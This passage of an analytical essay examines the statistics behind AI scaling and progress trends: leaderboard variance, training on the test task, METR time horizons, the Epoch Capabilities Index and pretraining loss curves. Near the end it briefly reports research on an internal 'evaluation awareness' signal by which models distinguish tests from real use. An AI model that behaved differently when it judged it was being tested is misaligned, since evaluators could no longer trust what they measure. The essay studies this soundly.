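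The evidence for this claim is weak. When Kearns let scores follow an S-shaped curve but left out size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the combined model. The change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the addition of size. After Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation must therefore come from something else. One candidate is the amount of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure. Another is shared ancestry, since fine-tunes of a strong base model will tend to do well on many subtasks at once.

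### One leaderboard and two measures of reliability

Hardy and colleagues applied methods designed for dependent data to the same leaderboard, using all six benchmarks and 4,287 entries submitted up to 13 March 2025. They first split the variation in scores among four groupings: the benchmark, the contributor who uploaded the model, the architecture, and the type of deployment, which covers choices such as chat tuning, merging and numerical precision. The groupings are crossed, meaning one contributor can upload models of several architectures and many contributors can use the same architecture. Each group and each combination of groups adds a random amount to the score. A second fit adds the logarithm of model size and gives every group its own random slope.

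| Source of variation | Share of variance in scores, size ignored | Share of variance in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 30% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 17% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 13% |
| Deployment | 1.9% | 3% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% | 37% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | – |

Benchmarks account for a large share of the variance mostly because some are harder than others. With that share removed, contributors account for 15% of the remaining variance. Contributors mattered more than architecture whether Hardy and colleagues defined the groups broadly or narrowly, with the number of groups ranging from 714 to 1,163 for contributors and from 54 to 1,120 for architectures. The researchers attribute this to unrecorded differences in data, compute and tuning.

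To measure how far one slope describes the whole leaderboard, they divide the square of the average slope β by the total variance of the random slopes:

signal-to-noise ratio = β² / Σσ²

reliability = β² / (β² + Σσ²)

The ratio is 1.12 and the reliability is 0.53. If every group had the same slope, the ratio would be infinite and the reliability would be 1. These values mean that the standard deviation of the slopes is 94% of their average. The published variances imply an average gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven is negative. Hardy and colleagues conclude that an average scaling law would be misleading.

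That conclusion needs a qualification, because 53% of the variation in slopes involves the benchmark, and a tenfold increase in size would not be expected to add equally many points to an easy test and a hard one. Dropping every term that involves the benchmark raises the signal-to-noise ratio to about 2.4 and the reliability to about 0.70. The remaining standard deviation is about 7 points per tenfold increase, or 65% of the average slope, so the gains from size still vary considerably across contributors and architectures.

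The second analysis replaces benchmark scores with estimated abilities. The probability that a model answers a question correctly depends on the question's difficulty, a general ability shared across all questions, and a separate ability for each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues regress these abilities on deployment type and the logarithm of model size, with a separate baseline for each contributor. They repeat the fit on 500 random sets of questions. General ability rises by 1.05 units per tenfold increase in size, with a reliability of 0.97.

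The formula is again the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and a variance, but the variance means something different here. Hardy and colleagues describe it as variation in the slope between contributors, but their detailed formula calculates it from how much the slope changes between sets of questions. Their published code also gives contributors separate levels but a common slope. Every repetition uses the same models, so a reliability of 0.97 means that choosing other questions from the same benchmarks would hardly change the slope. It doesn't show that the slope would be the same for other contributors or other families.

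The two indices contrasted in the abstract, 0.53 and 0.97, are "not directly exchangeable". This caveat, given in a footnote, deserves more prominence because readers could otherwise conclude from the contrast that a better measure of ability makes the scaling trend almost universal. A direct comparison would estimate how much the slope of general ability varies between contributors and architectures, as the first analysis did for raw scores.

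Size had little consistent effect on most of the benchmark-specific abilities. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, with a slope of 0.52 and a reliability of 0.57. A rising score on a benchmark may therefore reflect general ability more than the specific skill the benchmark is meant to test. How much more is uncertain, because this kind of statistical model tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has studied whether it does the same in data from AI models.

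Ranking models by estimated general ability also changed the order at the top of the leaderboard. Only one of the roughly 43 entries in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth.

Contributor and architecture are both imperfect proxies for a model's ancestry. One account may upload fine-tunes of both Llama and Qwen models, and hundreds of accounts may fine-tune the same Qwen checkpoint. Architecture is the closer proxy because Hardy and colleagues combine it with the model's generation, but models with the same architecture can still have separate origins, as the tests on Llama-style models showed. The analysis of general ability groups entries only by contributor, so if different people upload two fine-tunes of one checkpoint, it treats them as independent after accounting for size and deployment type. Also grouping entries by base model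 would show how much of the contributor effect is inherited from the base model.

### The price of pooling families

König and colleagues adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe what a pooled estimate does and doesn't establish. An estimate has statistical validity if the sample is good enough to make it reliable, and internal validity if it reflects a causal effect. It has external validity if the effect carries over to the training recipe of interest, and construct validity if the researcher changed and measured the things that the question was about.

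They define the effect of a change a on an outcome y separately for each recipe ψ:

τ(ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over chance variation. If the change is a tenfold increase in size with the rest of the recipe held fixed, τ(ψ) is a causal version of the within-family slope. A study that pools families estimates the average of τ(ψ) over whichever recipes are in its sample. That average is correct for a particular recipe only if the effect is the same for every recipe or that recipe is typical.

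Pooling published models improves statistical validity but may reduce external validity. If slopes vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, as the leaderboard figures suggest, a developer who relies on the average slope should expect an error of about that size, even if the average is known exactly. The developer's own models are a better guide once they give a slope estimate with a standard error below 7 points. If the developer has only two or three models of similar size, the pooled average is probably more accurate.

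Researchers often pool published models because they have little choice. Few training runs are fully documented, and developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts. Yet a description of the data mixture alone can have thousands of components. Analysts therefore drop most features of the recipe, any of which may be a confounder, and assume a simple curve, such as the S-shaped one Ruan and colleagues used.

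These comparisons also require positivity, meaning that the sample must contain every treatment value being compared. Nobody has published a model that combines the data and methods of 2020 with the compute of 2026, so an estimate of how such a model would perform depends entirely on the assumed curve.

The second is that the decision to publish must not distort the comparison. König and colleagues point out that publishing only the best of many private variants, as Meta did with Llama 4, makes a recipe look better than it is. Selection can also bias a slope. Suppose developers release a small model only if it is unusually good for its size, but release nearly every large one because it cost so much to train. The published small models would then be better than typical ones, and the fitted trend would be too flat. Adding more published models would not correct this, because they would have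 been selected in the same way.

Published models provide evidence at large scales but rarely isolate a cause, whereas small experiments can isolate a cause but provide little evidence about large scales. König and colleagues recommend pursuing several strategies in parallel. This is sensible because a weakness in only one strategy could not easily explain why they all agree.

### Calendar time and training for the test

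*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration of confounding by calendar time. It covers 56 base models (models without later chat or instruction tuning) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Around late 2023, developers began to report practices that prepare a model for benchmarks, such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. These practices need not involve leaked test questions. The researchers call them "training on the test task" and regard them as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

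They divided the models at November 2023 and fitted accuracy A to compute C:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and c is the point on the compute scale where accuracy starts to rise above it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

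The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test, making three passes through it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. The advantage of the newer models then shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

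Release dates can also distort the slope. Suppose the share of newer models in a sample rises by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Given the newer models' 19-point advantage on GSM8K, a line fitted without accounting for release date would overstate the gain from each tenfold increase in compute by 0.3 × 19 = 5.7 points, which come from preparation instead.

The study clusters its standard errors by model family, which matters because models in the same family usually fall on the same side of the date. With few families, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, so the original differences may be somewhat less certain than reported. The lack of a significant difference after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the groups are equal, but the difference shrank from 19 points to half a point, which is hard to dismiss.

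Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models only, using the same material. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a gap similar to the one between newer and older models. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed the gap between them.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model usually gets credit if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives, without seeing a list of options. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut their lead from 7 points to 1. Newer models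 seem to have become better at choosing a letter, without necessarily knowing more.

Fine-tuning also changed the comparisons between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and every Pythia model scored close to random guessing, so making Pythia larger seemed useless. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends. Much of the apparent difference in how efficiently the families turned compute into capability on these two tests came from how they had been prepared.

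Fine-tuning also made an apparently sudden improvement on MMLU more gradual. Before fine-tuning, older models began to score above chance at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20, about one twenty-third as much. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Giving credit for assigning more probability to the right answer didn't remove the sudden rise, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. Some of the small models evidently contained knowledge that they couldn't express in the required format.

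König and colleagues fairly object that fine-tuning changes the question, because the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to a task rather than how pretraining affects ability. If developers improved their models' mathematics by adding good mathematical text to pretraining, giving every model 600,000 worked problems could erase a real improvement along with the unfair advantage. The objection is stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU, where changing the format removed most of the gap without any fine-tuning. The adjusted scores are more useful for choosing a model to fine-tune, and the original scores for choosing one to use unchanged.

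### Is a trend across many developers more general?

Defenders of pooled trends can argue that a pattern found across many developers' models is more general than one found in a single family, even a carefully trained one. The result of a controlled experiment may depend on some peculiarity of its training recipe. No single peculiarity can explain a pattern that appears in models with different data, architectures and engineers.

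This argument is strong when the families are compared one by one. The results on test preparation support it, because once all 56 models had the same fine-tuning, compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU accuracy and 96% in GSM8K accuracy. This doesn't establish a general law, since there were only two tests and the researchers had prepared the models for both. But it suggests that families benefit from compute more similarly than their published scores imply.

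The argument is weaker when an analyst fits one line to all the models, because that line may mostly reflect differences between developers. In the invented example, performance improved with scale within every family, but the overall slope was negative. An analyst who claims that a trend is general should therefore report each family's slope and check whether the slopes agree.

Agreement between different developers' models is also less informative when it has a common cause. If ten laboratories all begin preparing their models for multiple-choice tests in the same year, their model families will all show the same apparent jump in ability. This agreement rules out an accident at one laboratory, but not an influence shared by all ten.

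Hardy and colleagues warn that the leaderboard's entries don't represent all language models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, when its organisers judged that progress in reasoning and agentic abilities had made its tests outdated. A trend fitted to its entries may hold across models from hundreds of contributors and still be a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

The direction of a pooled trend is usually more reliable than its size. In the leaderboard estimate without the benchmark terms, the standard deviation of the slopes is 65% of their average. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 94% would be positive, but the middle 95% would range from slightly below zero to more than twice the average. It is reasonable to generalise from such data that larger models tend to score higher, but not that a tenfold increase in size adds 11 points.

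## Trends over time among leading models

Public forecasts of AI progress usually rely on lines fitted to model performance by release date. The slope combines the effects of greater scale, better methods and preparation for the tests, but it can still be used for forecasting if that mixture stays the same. Its precision is harder to judge because a few developers make nearly all the leading models and each new model builds on the last, so they are not independent data points.

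### Two measures of progress

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that would take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls off with length. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa of METR explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that it doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised, because models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. A model can also be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released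 in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only about 70 minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fits its main trend only to models that set a record on release. The latest fit uses data from 1 September 2026 and has separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and for earlier models.

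| | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the recent trend | 20 since GPT-4 | 13 reasoning models |
| Their developers | OpenAI 11, Anthropic 8, Google 1 | OpenAI 10, Google 2, Anthropic 1 |
| What the bootstrap varies | task families, tasks and attempts | the models' estimated scores |
| Recent slope | doubles about every 4 months | 14 points a year |

The count of 20 comes from the appendix of *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry of METR. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025.

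Neither bootstrap resamples models or developers. METR's intervals show how much a model's horizon would change with other tasks of the same kind, and they are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa notes that the error bars are a bit smaller for comparisons between models, because the models' results are correlated. The more serious uncertainty about the slope is whether it would have been the same if other developers had made other discoveries. Epoch AI's forecast intervals include the scatter of models around the line, but are calculated as if each model's deviation were independent.

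### Inherited luck

If a developer finds an unusually good source of training data, its later models will use that source too. Because they all share this luck, including more of them in a trend estimate doesn't average it out.

The simplest way to represent this is a random walk with drift. Each model's score is its predecessor's score, plus steady progress at a rate μ, plus a random shock whose variance is σ² per year. (This is the covariance of a phylogenetic regression on a tree with no branches, where two models share all the history up to the earlier one's release.) The best estimate of μ is then the last score minus the first, divided by the elapsed time T, and

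standard error of μ = σ / √T

The number of releases doesn't appear in this formula. The models in the middle help to estimate σ but not μ.

With yearly shocks of 5 points, a trend estimated from two years of data has a standard error of 5/√2, or about 3.5 points a year. An analyst with 20 models evenly spaced over those two years, who assumed that each scattered independently around the line by 2 points, would report a standard error of about 0.8. Doubling the number of models released in the same period would cut the analyst's figure to 0.55 but leave the standard error from the yearly shocks at 3.5. Halving the 3.5 would take eight years of data.

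The estimated doubling time of the time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. In the METR figures that Epoch AI tabulated at the end of 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 5.6 months. Starting instead from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months.

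Epoch AI's 13 reasoning models allow a rough check of how closely real progress resembles a random walk. If the models' deviations from the trend line are independent, the standard error of the slope is 0.6 points a year. If every unexpected change from one model to the next persists, as in a random walk, the standard error is about 3.5 points a year. The deviations look more like the independent case. The correlation between consecutive models' deviations is 0.02, whereas a pure random walk would give about 0.3 on average in a series this short.

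I would not rely much on this, because 13 models are too few to distinguish 0.02 from 0.3 with any confidence. The models also cover only 21 months, which is too short to show how often large shocks occur. The introduction of reasoning models in September 2024 was one, and a forecast for 2030 has to allow for others. The standard error of 0.6 is therefore reasonable for describing the past two years but much too small for predicting the next five.

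### Only the record-setters

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models makes sense for someone who wants to know what the best available system can do, but it makes the observations less independent. Epoch AI's 13 models include o3 and o3-pro, which are 0.5 points apart, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which are 0.3 points apart, so each pair is closer to one observation than two.

Selection also raises record scores. A model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raises its score, and this effect grows with the number of contenders. Suppose several models are equally able and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of two will score 1.1 points above their true level, and the best of ten will score 3.1 points above it. If the number of contenders rose from two to ten over two years, the record would rise by about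 a point a year even if the models had not improved.

The size of this effect in real data is unclear, because errors in a benchmark affect many models alike. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI checked for a related problem, which is that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from three developers, whether or not they set a record, and with daily values interpolated between records.

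A trend line fitted to record-setting models can also switch from following one developer to following another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the frontier's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by 33 points in the next 20 months. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. I chose these endpoints after seeing the data, so the exact rates mean little, but OpenAI's progress clearly sped up earlier than Anthropic's. The single break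 in the industry's trend in 2024 therefore largely reflects one event at OpenAI.

nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up for the same reason, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), and that Anthropic did so later. The rival explanation for Anthropic is that its own coding agents had begun to speed up its research. Scores alone can't settle this. The two explanations do imply different futures, since a switch to a new training method happens once, whereas help from AI could keep growing.

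### Four curves through METR's data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's own method gives them the same predicted chance of success. Moss then fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time: a straight line (meaning the time horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off.

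All four fitted about equally well. The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and the curves then diverged:

| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

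The intervals around these dates are also wide. For 125 years, the straight line gives June 2031 to October 2033 and the quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval assumes that the shape of its trend is right, so it doesn't measure the total uncertainty. Moss adds that even these intervals are too narrow because they treat the human times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. Moss refitted all four to the longer series and found even smaller differences in fit. The early models also added a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. So adding old data may not help much if the process that produced them has since changed.

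Moss also claimed that METR's estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time are about ten times too long. METR staff disputed this, and Moss withdrew part of the argument after accepting that METR's method isn't limited to tasks of typical difficulty. Moss's correction would hardly affect the trend, because it would change the estimates for all models by a similar factor. In Moss's forecasting model, it moves the forecast dates by about one to two years.

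Kwa takes a similar view of long extrapolations in a note on the metric's limitations. In one well-known forecasting model of AI progress, an automated programmer could arrive anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on how fast the growth of the time horizon accelerates, and there is little data on that acceleration. Kwa stands by the long-run slope and thinks its precision matters more than the horizon of any single model. This is fair when horizons range from seconds to hours, since a twofold error in one model's horizon is only one doubling out of more than ten.

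### When the ruler bends

Errors in the time horizon do more harm if they grow with ability, because they then tilt the line. Barry's note on modelling choices found several that mostly affect the newest models. These are the changes for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when Barry wrote:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | down by up to about 35% |
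| Only tasks that METR has kept private | down by 40% |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down by 10–15% |
| Correction for errors in the human times | down by roughly 25–40% |

These changes overlap, so one can't add them up. The 40% drop comes almost entirely from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The drop shows how much a few long tasks can affect the result, whether or not the model was trained on them.

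Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted success curve fall slowly, which kept it above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply among the long tasks.

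Cutting the time horizon of just the last model, Opus 4.6, by 40% would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-4 only from about 4.9 to about 5.5 months. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, and METR's intervals do reflect it.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

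Leading models moved through the easier part of the time-horizon scale between 2023 and late 2024 and have been on the harder part since. If Fithian is right, the time horizon overstated progress in the first period compared with the second, so ability accelerated more than METR's plot suggests. The ECI's units also depend on a statistical model, so a straight line on that scale doesn't establish that progress is steady. The same scores could form a curve on another defensible scale.

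### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the 17 record-setters among 149 models, using data up to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models, picked out the new record-setters and refitted the segments. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1.

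This bootstrap treats the 149 models as independent draws. Under a random walk, the slopes on either side of the break are estimated from only 2.3 and 1.6 years of data, however many models there are. The standard error of their difference is σ√(1/2.3 + 1/1.6), or about σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The difference of 7.1 points would be about 3.5 standard errors if σ were 2 points, but only 1.4 if it were 5. Searching for the best breakpoint also makes a false alarm more likely, so the evidence for acceleration is strong only if lasting shocks are fairly small.

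The 90% interval for the breakpoint ended in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the break. This mismatch probably arose because Epoch AI required the two segments to meet. If scores jumped and then rose faster, joined segments can fit the jump only by starting the steeper one early.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* took a better approach in April 2026. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main test was the average prediction error over the following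 six months. Because this test uses data the curves were not fitted to, a flexible curve can't score well just by matching the scatter in old data.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the first three measures. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the precise growth rate remained uncertain. The test also counts each later model as a separate check on the forecast, although the checks are related.

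WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not recently been training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also notes that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

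The agreement of the other three measures makes acceleration more certain, but less so than if the measures were independent. They cover mostly the same models and consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Benchmark makers also choose tasks with current models in mind, and Kwa says that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. If many benchmarks therefore concentrate on skills that developers are about to train, the ECI and the time horizon can both curve upwards because of the same measurement artefact.

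Faster progress in programming is still real progress, and it matters a great deal for whether AI will speed up AI research. But WeirdML V2, the only one of the four measures that was less exposed to the new training, showed no acceleration. The case for a speed-up in 2024 is weak for tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as judging the quality of a research proposal.

### Thirteen losses from one developer

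OpenAI's record of its pretraining losses avoids some of these problems, because loss doesn't saturate as a benchmark does and nobody has to choose tasks of the right difficulty. But all 13 models in it come from one company. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's estimated rates imply that the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the previous three years.

The earlier period needs explaining as much as the later one. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-5.2 had a loss barely better than that of GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them 14 months apart. If only record-setting models were kept, as Epoch AI does, most of the early improvement would come from GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the later decline would start at a different time. With so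 few models, the shape of the trend depends on whether GPT-4.5, a single large model, is treated as an exception.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the steep segment reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. The alternative is that AI has begun to speed up OpenAI's research, in which case the fall should continue. Both explanations fit the 13 points, and the next few models will be more informative than any further analysis of the existing ones.

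The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, the change would have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the later break look sharper. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. All 13 losses come from the same text, so any peculiarity in that text affects them all.

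Loss also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The trends in loss and the ECI can therefore change at different times even if both measures are accurate. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested another reason why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while the ECI and METR's own index had not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

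Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, shows it beside OpenAI's, and both fall over time. A break at the same date in both curves would be better evidence of an industry-wide change than any number of additional OpenAI models.

Evidence from inside one company has a further weakness, because the company decides what outsiders may see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One published graph plots capability scores for Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. In the version redrawn in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay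 takes them to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. The points also fit well with a jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep as before. Readers can try such alternatives, but they can't check them against the evidence Anthropic withheld.

### How the forecasts fared

Trend lines fitted in 2025 mostly underestimated later progress. METR's original report noted that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster rate held up when METR added more models, with a doubling about every 3.5 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

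CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached their horizons one to three months ahead of the seven-month line. These results are better understood as one early departure that lasted than as four separate failures of the forecast. Three of the models come from OpenAI, and once the frontier is ahead of a line, the next model will probably be ahead of it too.

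Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew all this and still guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. In February the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

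The measurement of Opus 4.6 alone didn't strictly refute the slower trend, a doubling every seven months. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, that trend would give 6.4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and a doubling every four months would give 7.7. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both. Cotra's stronger reason was the raw results, in which Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take a person more than 8 hours. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so they can't test the new forecast of 100 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

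The ECI trend did better. The table starts from Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in November 2025, and applies the two slopes Epoch AI had estimated by the end of that year. The actual scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, except the last, which is from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026.

| Model | Release | At 8.3 points a year | At 15.5 points a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
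| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 154.9 | 156.4 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 155.5 | 157.6 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 156.6 | 159.7 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 157.7 | 161.7 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 161.2 | 168.1 | 174 |

Until June, forecasts from the faster slope were never off by more than about 2 points, while those from the slower slope were about 5 points too low in both April and June. This is the best evidence that the acceleration Epoch AI found was not just an artifact of the fit. An analyst who rejected the break as statistically doubtful and used the slower slope would have made much worse forecasts.

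Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 6 points above the faster trend line, equivalent to about five months of progress. Epoch AI's September forecast had predicted a score of 167.9 by the model's release date, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9, so the result was at the top of the interval. One result at the edge of a 90% interval isn't alarming, particularly when several new models had a chance to set the record. The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was close to the trend line.

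But Epoch AI reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 soon afterwards. The high score is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's models. It could still reflect something the two companies share, such as a training method that suits the benchmarks in the index. If the gain lasts, the next forecast should start from 174 instead of the old line. With the slope unchanged at 14 points a year, that would put the record at about 181 by May 2027 instead of 175.

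## Trends in safety-relevant behaviour

Claims such as "larger models are more honest" or "larger models are more aware of being tested" are based on far fewer models than claims about capability. Anyone can run a standard benchmark on a public model, and the Hugging Face leaderboard collected thousands of scores that way. Safety researchers often need access to a model's internal activity, or permission to retrain it, so many of their studies cover fewer than 20 models.

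These behaviours also depend heavily on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and admit uncertainty. A developer usually designs one post-training recipe and applies it to the whole family, so if three developers each release two sizes, the six models typically represent only three recipes. A recipe that works equally well at every size doesn't change a family's slope, but developers may put more effort into safety training for their largest model, in which case the slope reflects effort as well as size.

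*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) followed the open Olmo models through training, looking for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. The signal was already present before post-training, grew during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then stayed stable. The strength of this signal can therefore differ between two models of the same size just because one has had more post-training.

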